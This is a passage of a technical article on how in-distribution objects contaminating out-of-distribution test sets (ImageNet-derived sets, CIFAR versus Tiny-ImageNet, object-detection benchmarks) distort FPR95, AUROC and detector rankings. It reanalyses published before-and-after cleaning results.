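On Species, this ideal detector would have an FPR95 of 54.2% and an AUROC of 71.5%. It would accept about 217 of the 400 images, all of them showing an ID object, and would rank below the Mahalanobis score, which accepts 198. Contamination would therefore reverse the ranking of Mahalanobis and a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, although it could not reverse the ranking of Mahalanobis and MSP.

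Real detectors often score better than these limits. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives results for 21 detectors on the full version of each test set. The table compares the limits with the best results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight supervised classifiers in the paper's experiments.

| Test set | ID share | FPR95 limit | Best FPR95 | AUROC limit | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% | 70.3% | 94.6% |
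| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 30.0% | 73.3% | 92.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% | 86.6% | 97.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
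| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The best FPR95 is below its limit on nine of the eleven sets, and the best AUROC is above its limit on ten. Some of the FPR95 differences, such as those for Textures and ImageNet-O, are smaller than the uncertainty in the contaminated share, but the difference for Places is far larger than that uncertainty.

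A detector that scores better than the limit does so by rejecting images that show ID objects. The accepted contaminated images alone contribute $pa$ to the observed FPR95, so if the total is below $0.95p$, then $a$ must be below 95%. On Places, an FPR95 of 25.3% with 59.5% contamination means that $a$ is at most 43%, even if the detector accepts no clean images. The detector therefore rejects more than half of the Places images that show an ID object, and these rejections improve its score.

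### How contaminated images really score

The Species counts for ViT-B-224 allow a more direct check of whether contaminated images score like ordinary ID images. If they did, every detector would accept about 95% of them. Mahalanobis accepts 75% and MSP 86%. Across the eleven detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried on this network, the rate runs from 75% to 97%, and only a nearest-neighbour detector exceeds 95%. That detector also accepts 66% of the clean images, so it does not recognise ID objects well.

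AUROC gives a similar answer for EVA02-L. Its best result on the full Species set, 88.4%, comes from ViM, a detector that combines features with logits, and ViM reaches 97.4% on the cleaned sample. Putting these numbers into the AUROC formula gives

$$C = \frac{0.884 - 0.43 \times 0.974}{0.57} \approx 0.82$$

An ordinary ID image thus scores higher than a contaminated one about 82% of the time, rather than the 50% expected under the premise. The estimate stays between 80% and 83% for any contaminated share from 52% to 62%.

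There are several plausible reasons. An ID object in the background may have little influence on the network's output. An obscure fungus may belong to the mushroom class but not look much like the mushrooms in the training set. And some detectors' scores probably depend on the style of a photograph as well as the objects in it.

Style may explain an extreme result on Textures, where ViM on a network called BiT-m has an FPR95 of 5.5%, far below the limit of 24.3%. It accepts only 22 of the 400 images, six of them clean, so it accepts at most 16 of the 99 images in which the inspectors found an ID object. MSP on the same network accepts at least 82 of those 99. By the definition the test relies on, ViM's rejections of images with an ID object are mistakes, and they account for part of its excellent score, although one could argue that a close-up of a honeycomb is a poor example of a honeycomb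 and that a cautious detector may reject it.

### Why a formula cannot repair a published score

If contaminated images did score like ID images, anyone who knew $p$ could recover the true FPR95 without inspecting the images again. Jain and colleagues give the correction, which for FPR95 becomes

$$f = \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{obs}} - 0.95\,p}{1-p}$$

They tested their corrections on twelve datasets, hiding randomly selected positive examples among the negatives. Random selection makes the hidden examples typical of their class, so the test design guaranteed the premise.

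The correction fails on Species. For MSP on ViT-B-224 it gives an FPR95 of 28%, but the rate on clean images is 41%. For Mahalanobis it gives −11%, which is impossible. The correction subtracts about 217 contaminated images from the number accepted, which for Mahalanobis was only 198.

Without an assumption about $a$, the observed score only sets bounds on the true one. The bounds can be useless when contamination is high, because the 198 Species images that Mahalanobis accepts could include all 172 clean images or none of them. The bounds are tight on a nearly clean set. MSP on the same network has an observed FPR95 of 15.2% on the iNaturalist plants, and with 2.5% contamination the true rate must be between about 13.0% and 15.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 14.1% after cleaning.

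## Detectors scored before and after cleaning

The Species counts come from a larger experiment in 2023. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detectors on 26 ImageNet classifiers, before and after deleting every contaminated or undecided image from their samples. The FPR95 threshold depends only on ID images, so cleaning does not change it, and any change in the score comes from the deleted images.

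### Places

On Places, the FPR95 of ViT-B-224 falls after cleaning from 59.5% to 39.9% with MSP and from 58.3% to 32.0% with the Mahalanobis score. The published rates are consistent with a sample of 405 images. The team deleted 252 of them, of which 225 showed an ID object and 27 were undecided.

| Places images | Number | Mahalanobis accepts | MSP accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 153 | 49 (32.0%) | 61 (39.9%) |
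| Deleted | 252 | 187 (74.2%) | 180 (71.4%) |
| All | 405 | 236 (58.3%) | 241 (59.5%) |

Cleaning widens the gap between the two detectors from 1.2 points to 7.8. Judged only on the figures from before cleaning, the Mahalanobis score might seem hardly worth the extra computation. It accepted fewer of the contaminated images than MSP did on Species, but on Places it accepts seven more of the deleted images than MSP does. On Places, then, recognising ID objects does seem to reduce the better detector's lead before cleaning.

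A lead of 12 images out of 153 is still fairly weak evidence that Mahalanobis is better. Both detectors score the same images, so only the images on which they disagree can separate them. If they disagree on $d$ images and are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the difference between their totals will usually stay within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{d}$$

A difference of 12 images falls outside that range only if the detectors disagree on at most 37 of the 153. The published rates don't determine $d$, which could be anywhere from 12 to 110. On Species, the same test is conclusive because Mahalanobis leads by 42 clean images, and chance would explain a difference of only about 19 even if the two detectors never accepted the same clean image.

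### All eleven test sets

The Mahalanobis score works unusually well with the vision transformer. Results are more mixed for a ConvNeXt-B network, also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows its FPR95 in 2023.

| Test set | MSP, all images | MSP, clean images | Mahalanobis, all images | Mahalanobis, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 58.3% | 35.9% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Species | 63.5% | 40.1% | 57.8% | 29.1% |
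| SSB-easy | 56.0% | 30.5% | 58.5% | 41.7% |
| SSB-hard | 63.5% | 51.0% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| C-OOD | 46.5% | 36.8% | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 66.5% | 56.6% | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| 360OpenSet | 44.2% | 30.5% | 45.6% | 35.2% |
| Textures | 51.2% | 38.5% | 32.0% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 61.3% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 32.0% | 30.2% | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| iNaturalist plants | 18.0% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

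Four of these rows differ from the published ones. For SSB-easy, SSB-hard, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSet, the published full-sample columns seem to cover only the deleted images. On ImageNet-1K-OOD, for example, the paper lists 80.6% for MSP before cleaning and 56.6% after. If 80.6% referred to all 400 images, MSP would have accepted 322 of them. It accepted 133 of the 235 clean images, so the other 189 would have to come from only 165 deleted ones. The figure fits the deleted images alone, since 133 of 165 is 80.6%. The two groups together give 266 of 400, or 66.5%, so cleaning lowers the score by about 10 points instead of the 24 implied by the published columns. The table uses this correction for all four sets.

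Even with the correction, every rate falls, but the size of the fall depends on more than the share of contaminated images. ImageNet-O and Textures have similar shares, yet cleaning lowers the FPR95 of MSP by 3 points on ImageNet-O and by nearly 13 on Textures. MSP accepts most of the clean images in ImageNet-O too because of the dataset's confidence filter, so removing the ID objects makes little difference.

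Bitterwolf and colleagues report that cleaning helped the Mahalanobis score more than MSP on each of the four sets they charted for the vision transformer. With ConvNeXt-B, however, MSP gains more on several sets. On SSB-easy, its FPR95 falls by 25.5 points, against 16.8 for Mahalanobis, which widens its lead from 2.5 points to 11.3. In eight of the eleven sets, the detector that does better on clean images also gains more from cleaning. The exceptions are ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist plants, where FPR95 falls by no more than about 3 points for either detector. Contamination therefore mostly makes the better detector's lead look smaller, whether or not that detector is feature-based.

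### Whether contamination penalises stronger networks

The images of the flying fox with the oranges and the empty desert road both illustrate the claim that contamination penalises better networks for recognising ID objects. In the desert image, the vision transformer recognises the pole and is marked wrong, while the ResNet-50 does not confidently recognise anything and is marked correct for rejecting the image.

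The team chose these pictures as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The before-and-after results allow a broader check, because the 26 classifiers include some pairs with the same architecture, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one trained only on ImageNet-1K. The pretrained version of ViT-B-384, a vision transformer that takes larger images than ViT-B-224, classifies 86.0% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, against 81.1% for the version without pretraining. These are their results with MSP on Species:

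| Species images | Number | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 172 | 72 (41.9%) | 106 (61.6%) |
| Showing an ID object | 228 | 191 (83.8%) | 207 (90.8%) |
| All | 400 | 263 (65.8%) | 313 (78.2%) |

The stronger network accepts fewer of the images with ID objects, the opposite of what happened with the pole. It also accepts fewer of the deleted Places images, 187 compared with 200 for the weaker network.

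The threshold probably explains this. A network that gives low confidence to many ordinary ID images needs a low threshold to accept 95% of them, which also lets in more images of every other kind. In the pole example, both networks happened to have the same threshold, so only recognition made a difference.

Contamination still reduces the stronger network's lead in this comparison, from 19.8 points on the clean images to 12.5 on the full Species sample. The lead shrinks because the two networks treat the contaminated images more alike than the clean ones, even though the stronger network does not recognise more ID objects.

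Another pair does behave as the team described. DeiT3-B-224, a vision transformer with a different training recipe, also comes with and without pretraining. With MSP, both versions accept 293 of the 400 Species images, so they get the same score. But the pretrained version accepts 92 clean images and 201 with an ID object, while the other accepts 100 and 193. The pretrained version's eight additional correct acceptances cancel out its eight additional correct rejections. The difference is small, but it shows how a tie on a contaminated set can hide one network's advantage.

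Some detectors are designed so that they should reject certain ID objects. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that multiplies the classifier's largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a measure of how closely the image resembles the average training image of the class the classifier chose. The comparison uses the network's features both before and after the final layer weights them. If the classifier misnames a known object, the image is compared with the wrong class's average, and the score drops. *COSTARR* suggests this may be useful, since a misnamed object is likely to cause an error later in a system. On a contaminated OOD set, though, rejecting a misnamed ID object would count as a correct OOD detection. A detector can be strong by reasonable standards without accepting every ID object, so the effect of contamination on it has to be measured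 case by case.

### Changes in the ranking of detectors

In some of the 2023 results, cleaning changes which of two detectors does better. In each row below, detector A does at least as well as detector B on the full sample but worse on the clean images.

| Network and test set | Detector A, FPR95 before and after | Detector B, FPR95 before and after | B's lead in clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
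| EfficientNetV2-M, Species | MSP, 67.0% to 45.3% | Mahalanobis, 68.2% to 39.0% | 11 of 172 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Species | MSP, 63.5% to 40.1% | Cosine, 63.5% to 32.6% | 13 of 172 |
| EfficientNet-B7, Places | Energy, 52.3% to 39.9% | Cosine, 57.0% to 31.4% | 13 of 153 |
| BiT-m, Species | ViM, 47.0% to 22.7% | Relative Mahalanobis, 49.5% to 20.3% | 4 of 172 |

The cosine score measures the angle between an image's features and the nearest class mean, ignoring the length of the feature vector. The relative Mahalanobis score compares the distance to the nearest class mean with the distance to the mean of the whole training set, so unusual features unrelated to any class affect an image's score less.

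With ConvNeXt-B, MSP and the cosine score each accept 254 of the 400 Species images. The cosine score accepts 13 more images with an ID object and 13 fewer clean ones, so it is better on both groups but gets the same overall result. The EfficientNet-B7 case is the most misleading of the four. The energy score leads the cosine score by 4.7 points before cleaning and trails it by 8.5 points afterward, because the cosine score accepts 183 of the 252 deleted images and the energy score accepts only 151.

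However, none of these reversals is secure. By the disagreement test, the 13-image leads are larger than chance would usually produce only if the two detectors disagree on at most 43 clean images, and the 11-image lead only if they disagree on at most 31. The BiT-m result is weaker still, because ViM and relative Mahalanobis would have to disagree on no images other than the four that separate them. The cleaned samples are public, so anyone who reruns the detectors could count the disagreements.

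Another reason for caution is that these four cases were selected because they reversed, out of 15,730 possible comparisons (55 pairs of detectors on each of 26 networks and eleven test sets). A search through that many will turn up reversals even if contamination has only a modest effect. The deleted images did change the order within these samples, but it is less certain that B would still beat A on thousands of clean images.

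### Cleaning compared with changing the images

Bitterwolf and colleagues show a larger change in rankings in a chart that compares detectors' average FPR95 on the old, contaminated sets and on NINCO, their own test set of 5,879 individually checked images. For the pretrained ViT-B-384, ViM is the best detector on the old sets and Mahalanobis is the best on NINCO, while relative Mahalanobis moves from sixth place to second. These changes can't all be credited to the removal of ID objects, because NINCO also has different images.

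The team's averages on the cleaned samples of the old sets help to separate them, because those samples contain only old images:

| Detector with ViT-B-384 | Mean FPR95, old sets after cleaning | Mean FPR95, NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 22.4% | 27.5% |
| ViM | 22.4% | 32.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 25.5% | 31.2% |
| Energy | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| Maximum logit | 27.0% | 37.8% |

After cleaning, ViM and Mahalanobis are tied for first, and relative Mahalanobis is already third, only 0.2 points ahead of the energy score. Cleaning seems to account for most of relative Mahalanobis's rise in the ranking. Cleaning also removes ViM's lead, but ViM falls behind both Mahalanobis scores only when the images change. If the average for the contaminated sets includes the four faulty columns, the starting positions in the chart may not be exact.

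The chart also ranks networks by their results with MSP. On the contaminated sets, the best networks are vision transformers pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. A CLIP-pretrained network still leads after those sets are cleaned, with a mean FPR95 of 37.3% against 38.6% for ConvNeXt-B. On NINCO, ConvNeXt-B does better, with 47.2% against 48.8% and 50.2% for the two best CLIP-pretrained networks. Most of that reversal must come from the new images rather than the cleaning, perhaps because NINCO's classes are harder for CLIP-pretrained networks in particular.

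### EVA02-L in 2026

In September 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared EVA02-L's results on the full test sets with its results on the clean images from the 2023 audit. Each figure in the table is the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors.

| Test set | Clean images | Best on the full set | Best on the clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 172 | 40.2% (Mahalanobis) | 15.1% (Mahalanobis++) |
| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0% (NECO) | 7.3% (GEN) |
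| Places | 153 | 25.3% (NNGuide) | 9.2% (Mahalanobis++) |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 235 | 48.2% (NAC) | 35.7% (NAC) |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% (Mahalanobis++) | 9.7% (Mahalanobis++) |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% (ViM) | 24.0% (Energy) |
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 18.0% (Mahalanobis++) | 12.3% (Mahalanobis++) |
| C-OOD | 212 | 13.8% (Mahalanobis++) | 9.0% (GEN) |
| 360OpenSet | 236 | 11.9% (ReAct) | 7.2% (NECO) |
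| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% (Mahalanobis++) | 4.3% (NECO) |
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% (ViM) | 0.5% (ViM) |

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before it measures distances. GEN uses only the network's outputs, and ReAct limits unusually large feature values before computing an energy score. The other detectors that first appear in the table use the features in other ways.

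The average falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. The largest drops are on Species, SSB-easy and Places, the three most contaminated sets. On the two nearly clean sets, the changes are too small to be meaningful. The 0.5% for the iNaturalist plants, for instance, is two images out of 383.

Unlike the 2023 experiment, this one scores detectors on different sets of images before and after cleaning. The full SSB-easy set has 50,000 images and its cleaned sample has 151, so some of the difference could come from which images are in the sample. Choosing the best of 21 detectors on the same images used to score it also makes the small samples look somewhat easier than they are, because one of the 21 is likely to do well by chance. That could lower the smaller sets' figures by a few points, but it can't explain falls of 16 to 25 points.

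The best detector changes between the full set and the clean images on seven of the eleven sets, but the same problem makes these changes hard to interpret. On SSB-easy, the best detector accepts only 11 of the 151 clean images, so one or two images could decide which detector comes first. The 2023 tables compare the same detector on each full set and its clean sample, but the paper does not.

Cleaning widens the gap between the two halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and luck is unlikely to explain the change. On the full sets, the best FPR95 is 30.0% for the "easy" half and 33.1% for the "hard" half. On the clean images, the figures are 7.3% and 24.0%. SSB-easy does seem to be easy for a modern classifier, as its builders intended, but the ID objects in it made it look almost as difficult as SSB-hard.

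ImageNet-1K-OOD, by contrast, is still the hardest of the eleven sets after cleaning. NAC, the best detector on both versions, accepts 35.7% of the clean images as in-distribution (ID). ID objects therefore probably don't cause most of the difficulty, unless the 2023 inspectors overlooked many of them.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also pools all 2,715 clean images and scores each classifier on them. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ reaches an FPR95 of 12.2%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. This figure is more reliable than those for the separate samples because it comes from one detector on a much larger collection.

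Cleaning removes more than a third of the apparent errors of the stronger classifier, EVA02-L, and hardly any of those of the weaker one, ResNet-50. Weighted by each set's share of the pooled clean images, the full sets give EVA02-L an average best FPR95 of about 20%, compared with 12.2% on the pool. For ResNet-50, the average is about 54% on the full sets and 51.6% on the pool. EVA02-L therefore seems to make a bit more than a third as many errors as ResNet-50 on the contaminated sets, but it makes less than a quarter as many on the clean images.

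## Contamination in CIFAR and object-detection tests

Before the ImageNet audit, researchers had already found ID objects in OOD test sets with much smaller images. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021. CIFAR-10 appeared in 87% of them, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, appeared in 38%. A common test treated CIFAR-10 as ID and all of Tiny-ImageNet as OOD.

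Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet share classes. CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class, and six of Tiny-ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Detectors had nevertheless separated the two datasets almost perfectly, which meant they were rejecting dogs that the classifier had learned to recognise. The test counted each of these rejections as a success.

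### Counting the shared images

Yang and colleagues first marked whole test classes, such as "Chihuahua" and "Persian cat", as ID, which deals with categorical contamination. They then went through the other classes for single images that show an ID object, such as a dog in a bucket, which deals with incidental contamination.

| ID classes | Test set | Images | Counted as ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
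| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 2,502 | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 36,500 | 2,727 | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 10,000 | 2,429 | 24.3% |

The paper's introduction gives the overlap between Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as around 15%, but the detailed count is 12%. LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, is clean when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set but badly contaminated when CIFAR-100 is, probably because CIFAR-100 includes beds, chairs, couches and tables, while CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles.

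The team did not delete the shared images. They moved them to the ID side of the test, so that a detector now had to accept a Tiny-ImageNet dog, and called the result semantically coherent OOD detection (SC-OOD). These are the scores of three published detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny-ImageNet as the other dataset:

| Detector | FPR95, original test | FPR95, SC-OOD | AUROC, original test | AUROC, SC-OOD |
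|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

ODIN refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image before scoring it. MCD trains two classifiers to give different predictions on outlier images and uses the difference between their predictions as the score.

### Why moving a few images can ruin FPR95

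A detector that responds only to an image's source would rank all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images above every Tiny-ImageNet image, and would score Tiny-ImageNet's dogs no differently from its other images. Its FPR95 on the original test would be zero.

Now move $m$ shared images to the ID side. The threshold has to accept 95% of $10{,}000 + m$ images. Accepting every CIFAR image is no longer enough if $m$ is large, so the threshold must drop until it also accepts a share $a$ of the moved images:

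$$10{,}000 + m\,a = 0.95\,(10{,}000 + m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 0.95 - \frac{500}{m}$$

The detector cannot distinguish the moved images from the rest of Tiny-ImageNet, so it accepts the same share, $a$, of the true OOD images, and $a$ is its new FPR95. This is 62% with 1,500 moved images (the 15% given in the introduction) and 54% with the 1,207 that the team counted. For CIFAR-100, with 2,502 shared images, it would be 75%.

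If $m$ is below about 526, the moved images make up less than 5% of the ID side, so the threshold can reject all of them and FPR95 stays at zero. AUROC instead changes gradually with $m$. With 1,207 moved images, 89% of the ID images still score above every OOD image and the other 11% score above an OOD image half the time, so AUROC falls only from 100% to about 95%.

### How much of the rise came from resizing

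The calculated 54% is close to the 51% to 69% that the team measured, but most of that agreement is a coincidence. SC-OOD changed more than the labels. An appendix to the paper breaks the rise in FPR95 into steps:

| Test images | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet test images, nearest-neighbour resizing | 0.46% | 1.56% | 0.01% |
| Validation images, same resizing | 14.3% | 22.8% | 59.1% |
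| Validation images, bilinear resizing | 49.9% | 45.6% | 61.5% |
| The same, with shared images counted as ID | 55.0% | 50.6% | 68.6% |

Counting the shared images as ID added 5 to 7 points, about a tenth of the total rise. AUROC changed by at most half a point in that step.

Tiny-ImageNet images are larger than CIFAR's and have to be shrunk to fit the network. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each region, which leaves a grainy image. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which gives a smooth image like those in CIFAR. On the original test, a detector could reject Tiny-ImageNet images for their grain alone.

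The team switched from test to validation images because the validation images have public labels, which they needed for the sorting. Both sets come from the same 200 classes, yet MCD's FPR95 rose from almost zero to 59%, which is harder to explain. MCD trains on outlier images, and Yang and colleagues found elsewhere that it overfits them, so it may have learned peculiarities of the original files.

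LSUN offers a check on this division of the blame, since only two of its images moved. In the team's main experiments, which used a different network, the energy score's FPR95 was 50.6% on LSUN and 57.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. LSUN was nearly as hard as Tiny-ImageNet, even though it had practically no contamination and Tiny-ImageNet had 12%.

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe an earlier experiment in which Tack and colleagues also noticed the grain in the usual shrunken copies of LSUN, which they could detect with a score that measured only how smooth an image was. Kim and colleagues resized the LSUN images properly and tested the Mahalanobis score on them. Its published AUROC for CIFAR-100 against LSUN was 98.2%, but on the properly resized images it was 51.8%, close to chance. They had trained their network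 on only 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a 46-point drop.

### What the last step still shows

The shared images account for a small change of 5 to 7 points, but its direction is unexpected, because a detector that recognised dogs from either source would have improved in that step.

After the resizing, ODIN accepts 4,990 (49.9%) of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet images. If it scored the 1,207 shared images like CIFAR images, about 1,147 of those acceptances would be correct, leaving 3,843 errors among 8,793 true OOD images. Moving the shared images to the in-distribution set would then leave the threshold unchanged, and FPR95 would fall to 44%. Instead, it rose to 55%. The same calculation gives 39% for the energy score and 57% for MCD, again 11 or 12 points below the measured values. All three detectors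 must therefore score the shared images well below ordinary CIFAR images, even without the grain.

Yang and colleagues regard this as a fault because they consider the covariate shift between CIFAR dogs and ImageNet dogs negligible. Their own results cast some doubt on that. The plain ResNet-18 in their main experiments classifies 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 92.5% once the shared Tiny-ImageNet images are added. That drop implies that it classifies only about 72% of the shared images correctly. The classifier is evidently less accurate on these dogs and cars than on CIFAR's, and a low score for an image it may well misclassify is not simply a mistake. Rejecting a dog from another source is also correct under the field's older, broader aim, which is for a detector to flag any change in the data. Yang and colleagues reply that such a detector would be of little use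 in a self-driving car, which has to recognise cars that look a little different from those in its training set.

### Rewarded on CIFAR, penalised on ImageNet

Detectors rejected nearly all of the contaminated images in the original CIFAR test, and these rejections were scored as correct. In the ImageNet test sets, they accepted most of the contaminated images, which counted as errors. ODIN also rejected almost all of the clean images in the CIFAR test, so contamination barely changed its measured FPR95.

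The remedy for CIFAR therefore differs from the one Bitterwolf and colleagues applied to their ImageNet samples, which was to delete the shared images. Deleting them from the original CIFAR test would have left ODIN with an FPR95 of about half a percent and its dependence on grain undiscovered. Counting those images as ID tests whether the detector accepts a familiar object from an unfamiliar source, which deletion cannot test. However, FPR95 then mixes two abilities, since it can rise because the detector accepts unknown objects or because it rejects known ones, which lowers the threshold.

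### Removing classes by name

Kim and colleagues used WordNet to try to prevent the overlap. They wanted to use Tiny-ImageNet as a source of outliers for training and tuning detectors, alongside a benchmark made from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100's classes have no WordNet identifiers, so the team assigned them by hand. They then removed every Tiny-ImageNet class that was identical to a CIFAR-100 class or lay anywhere below one in the WordNet hierarchy. For example, they removed "school bus" because it lies below "bus", and "bullet train" because it lies below "train". The rule removed 42 of the 200 classes.

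At 50 images per class, 42 classes hold 2,100 of the 10,000 images, which is fairly close to the 2,502 that Yang and colleagues counted as in-distribution for CIFAR-100. The difference of about 400 probably comes partly from incidental contamination and partly from disagreements about what a class includes.

The two methods give conflicting results for LSUN. Kim and colleagues compared its ten scene names with CIFAR-100's class names, found no match, and concluded that the datasets do not overlap in meaning. Yang and colleagues marked almost a quarter of LSUN's images as in-distribution for the same 100 classes.

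Kim and colleagues used a stricter rule about names for a second benchmark, based on ImageNet. Under this rule, they also removed any class with a close WordNet relative among the ImageNet classes, and they allowed for variant spellings such as "chimp" for "chimpanzee". This left only 32 of the 101 classes in a food dataset and 82 of the 365 in Places365.

Recalcati and colleagues compared matching class names with human judgement as ways to find ID classes among OOD images. They reversed the usual roles of the datasets, using a classifier trained on the scenes of Places365 and taking OOD images from ImageNet-1K. Matching names found 32 shared classes, while labelling by hand marked 356 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. The hand-labelling criterion was generous because it included objects typical of a scene, such as a bed for a bedroom. With the 32 classes removed, a detector that uses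 a separate classifier trained on the network's features had the best AUROC, 71.3% against 69.8% for the largest logit. On the hand-labelled benchmark, which also included images from another scene collection, the largest logit came first. The team warn that their labels may reward the network's biases. For instance, if the network classifies any image with a dog as a veterinarian's office, that would count as recognising something familiar.

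### Dining tables and people in object-detection tests

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and labels it. Like a classifier, it chooses labels from a fixed list of classes, so it may label a zebra as a horse if the list has no zebra class. An OOD filter then scores every box and should reject the one around the zebra.

Most work on such filters uses a benchmark released in 2022 with the VOS method. Its ID datasets are Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, and BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The OOD images come from two general photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, and should contain no objects from the ID classes. Every box a detector predicts on these images therefore counts as wrong, whatever it contains.

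Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (*FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025) inspected these images and found 142 with a dining table, 106 with a person or part of one, and 4 with some other ID object. "Dining table" and "person" are both Pascal VOC classes. The tables were missed because the labels name what is on them, such as forks, pizza and wine glasses. In OpenImages, people can be labelled by body part, such as "human beard" or "human arm", so an automatic search for the word "person" would miss them.

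The team removed these images, first by label and then by eye, added new ones, and divided the Pascal VOC part by similarity to the ID classes. Forks are on both the team's list of labels that signal a dining table and its list of objects that only resemble one, so the classification of a picture with a fork depends on whether the table is visible.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that around 13% of the objects detected in the benchmark's OOD images belong to ID classes. They measured contamination in boxes, which are a more relevant unit than images because an image without a box has no effect on the score. Montoya and colleagues found that a standard object detector trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the MS-COCO pictures. A picture with a clearly visible person will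 nearly always get a box, so contaminated images probably have a disproportionate effect on the score.

If 13% of the boxes show ID objects, a filter that accepts 95% of these and rejects all the others would have an FPR95 of about 12%. That is a smaller penalty than on most of the ImageNet test sets, and cleaning seems to have changed the results less. With Pascal VOC as ID, the VOS method has an FPR95 of 46% on the old MS-COCO images and 54% on the old OpenImages ones. On the corresponding new sets, Montoya and colleagues measured 45% for both halves of MS-COCO, and 60% and 49% for the two halves of OpenImages. The comparison is loose because the new sets also include added images, and cleaning could have lowered the FPR95 by a few points without this showing in the results.

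Wu and colleagues also describe the reverse error, unknown objects in the ID images. Some of these images show camels and penguins, which are not among the training classes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 boxes on the ID images contain such animals and the filter correctly rejects them all. A threshold set to accept 95% of the boxes rejects 50, so it can reject only 30 of the 980 genuine ones and must accept about 97% of them. This looser threshold also accepts more unknown objects in the OOD images, which lowers the filter's score even though it was right to reject the animals.

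### Source differences in the same benchmark

The ID and OOD images in this benchmark come from different collections, so a filter can also use differences unrelated to the objects, as on CIFAR. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) checks for this by scoring, for each box, another box of the same size placed in the same image where the object detector had found nothing. A filter that judges only objects should be unable to distinguish ID background from OOD background, giving an AUROC of 50%.

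Their own filter stayed within 6 points of that for three of the four pairs of datasets, but it reached 73.5% with Pascal VOC against OpenImages. Part of its 94.5% AUROC on the actual test may therefore come from the look of the pictures, although the check does not show how much. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared once the known and unknown objects both came from MS-COCO.

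A filter loses points when it accepts a person in an OpenImages picture, but it can gain points by reacting to the style of OpenImages. These two faults in the same benchmark could make the published score too low or too high.

### Medical images

No comparable count of ID objects has turned up for medical imaging or for image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. One result in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical OOD benchmarks, would justify checking its OOD images for ID objects. A classifier of surgical instruments averaged 94% confidence when it labelled an instrument a "grasper" in the OOD images, against 79% in the ID images, and detectors that rely on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of only 34%. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes this to a bias towards the "grasper" label for instruments that fit no other class. Graspers in the OOD set could produce the same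 pattern, but only if they were easier to recognise than those in the ID set, because contaminated images that score like ordinary ID images cannot bring AUROC below 50%.

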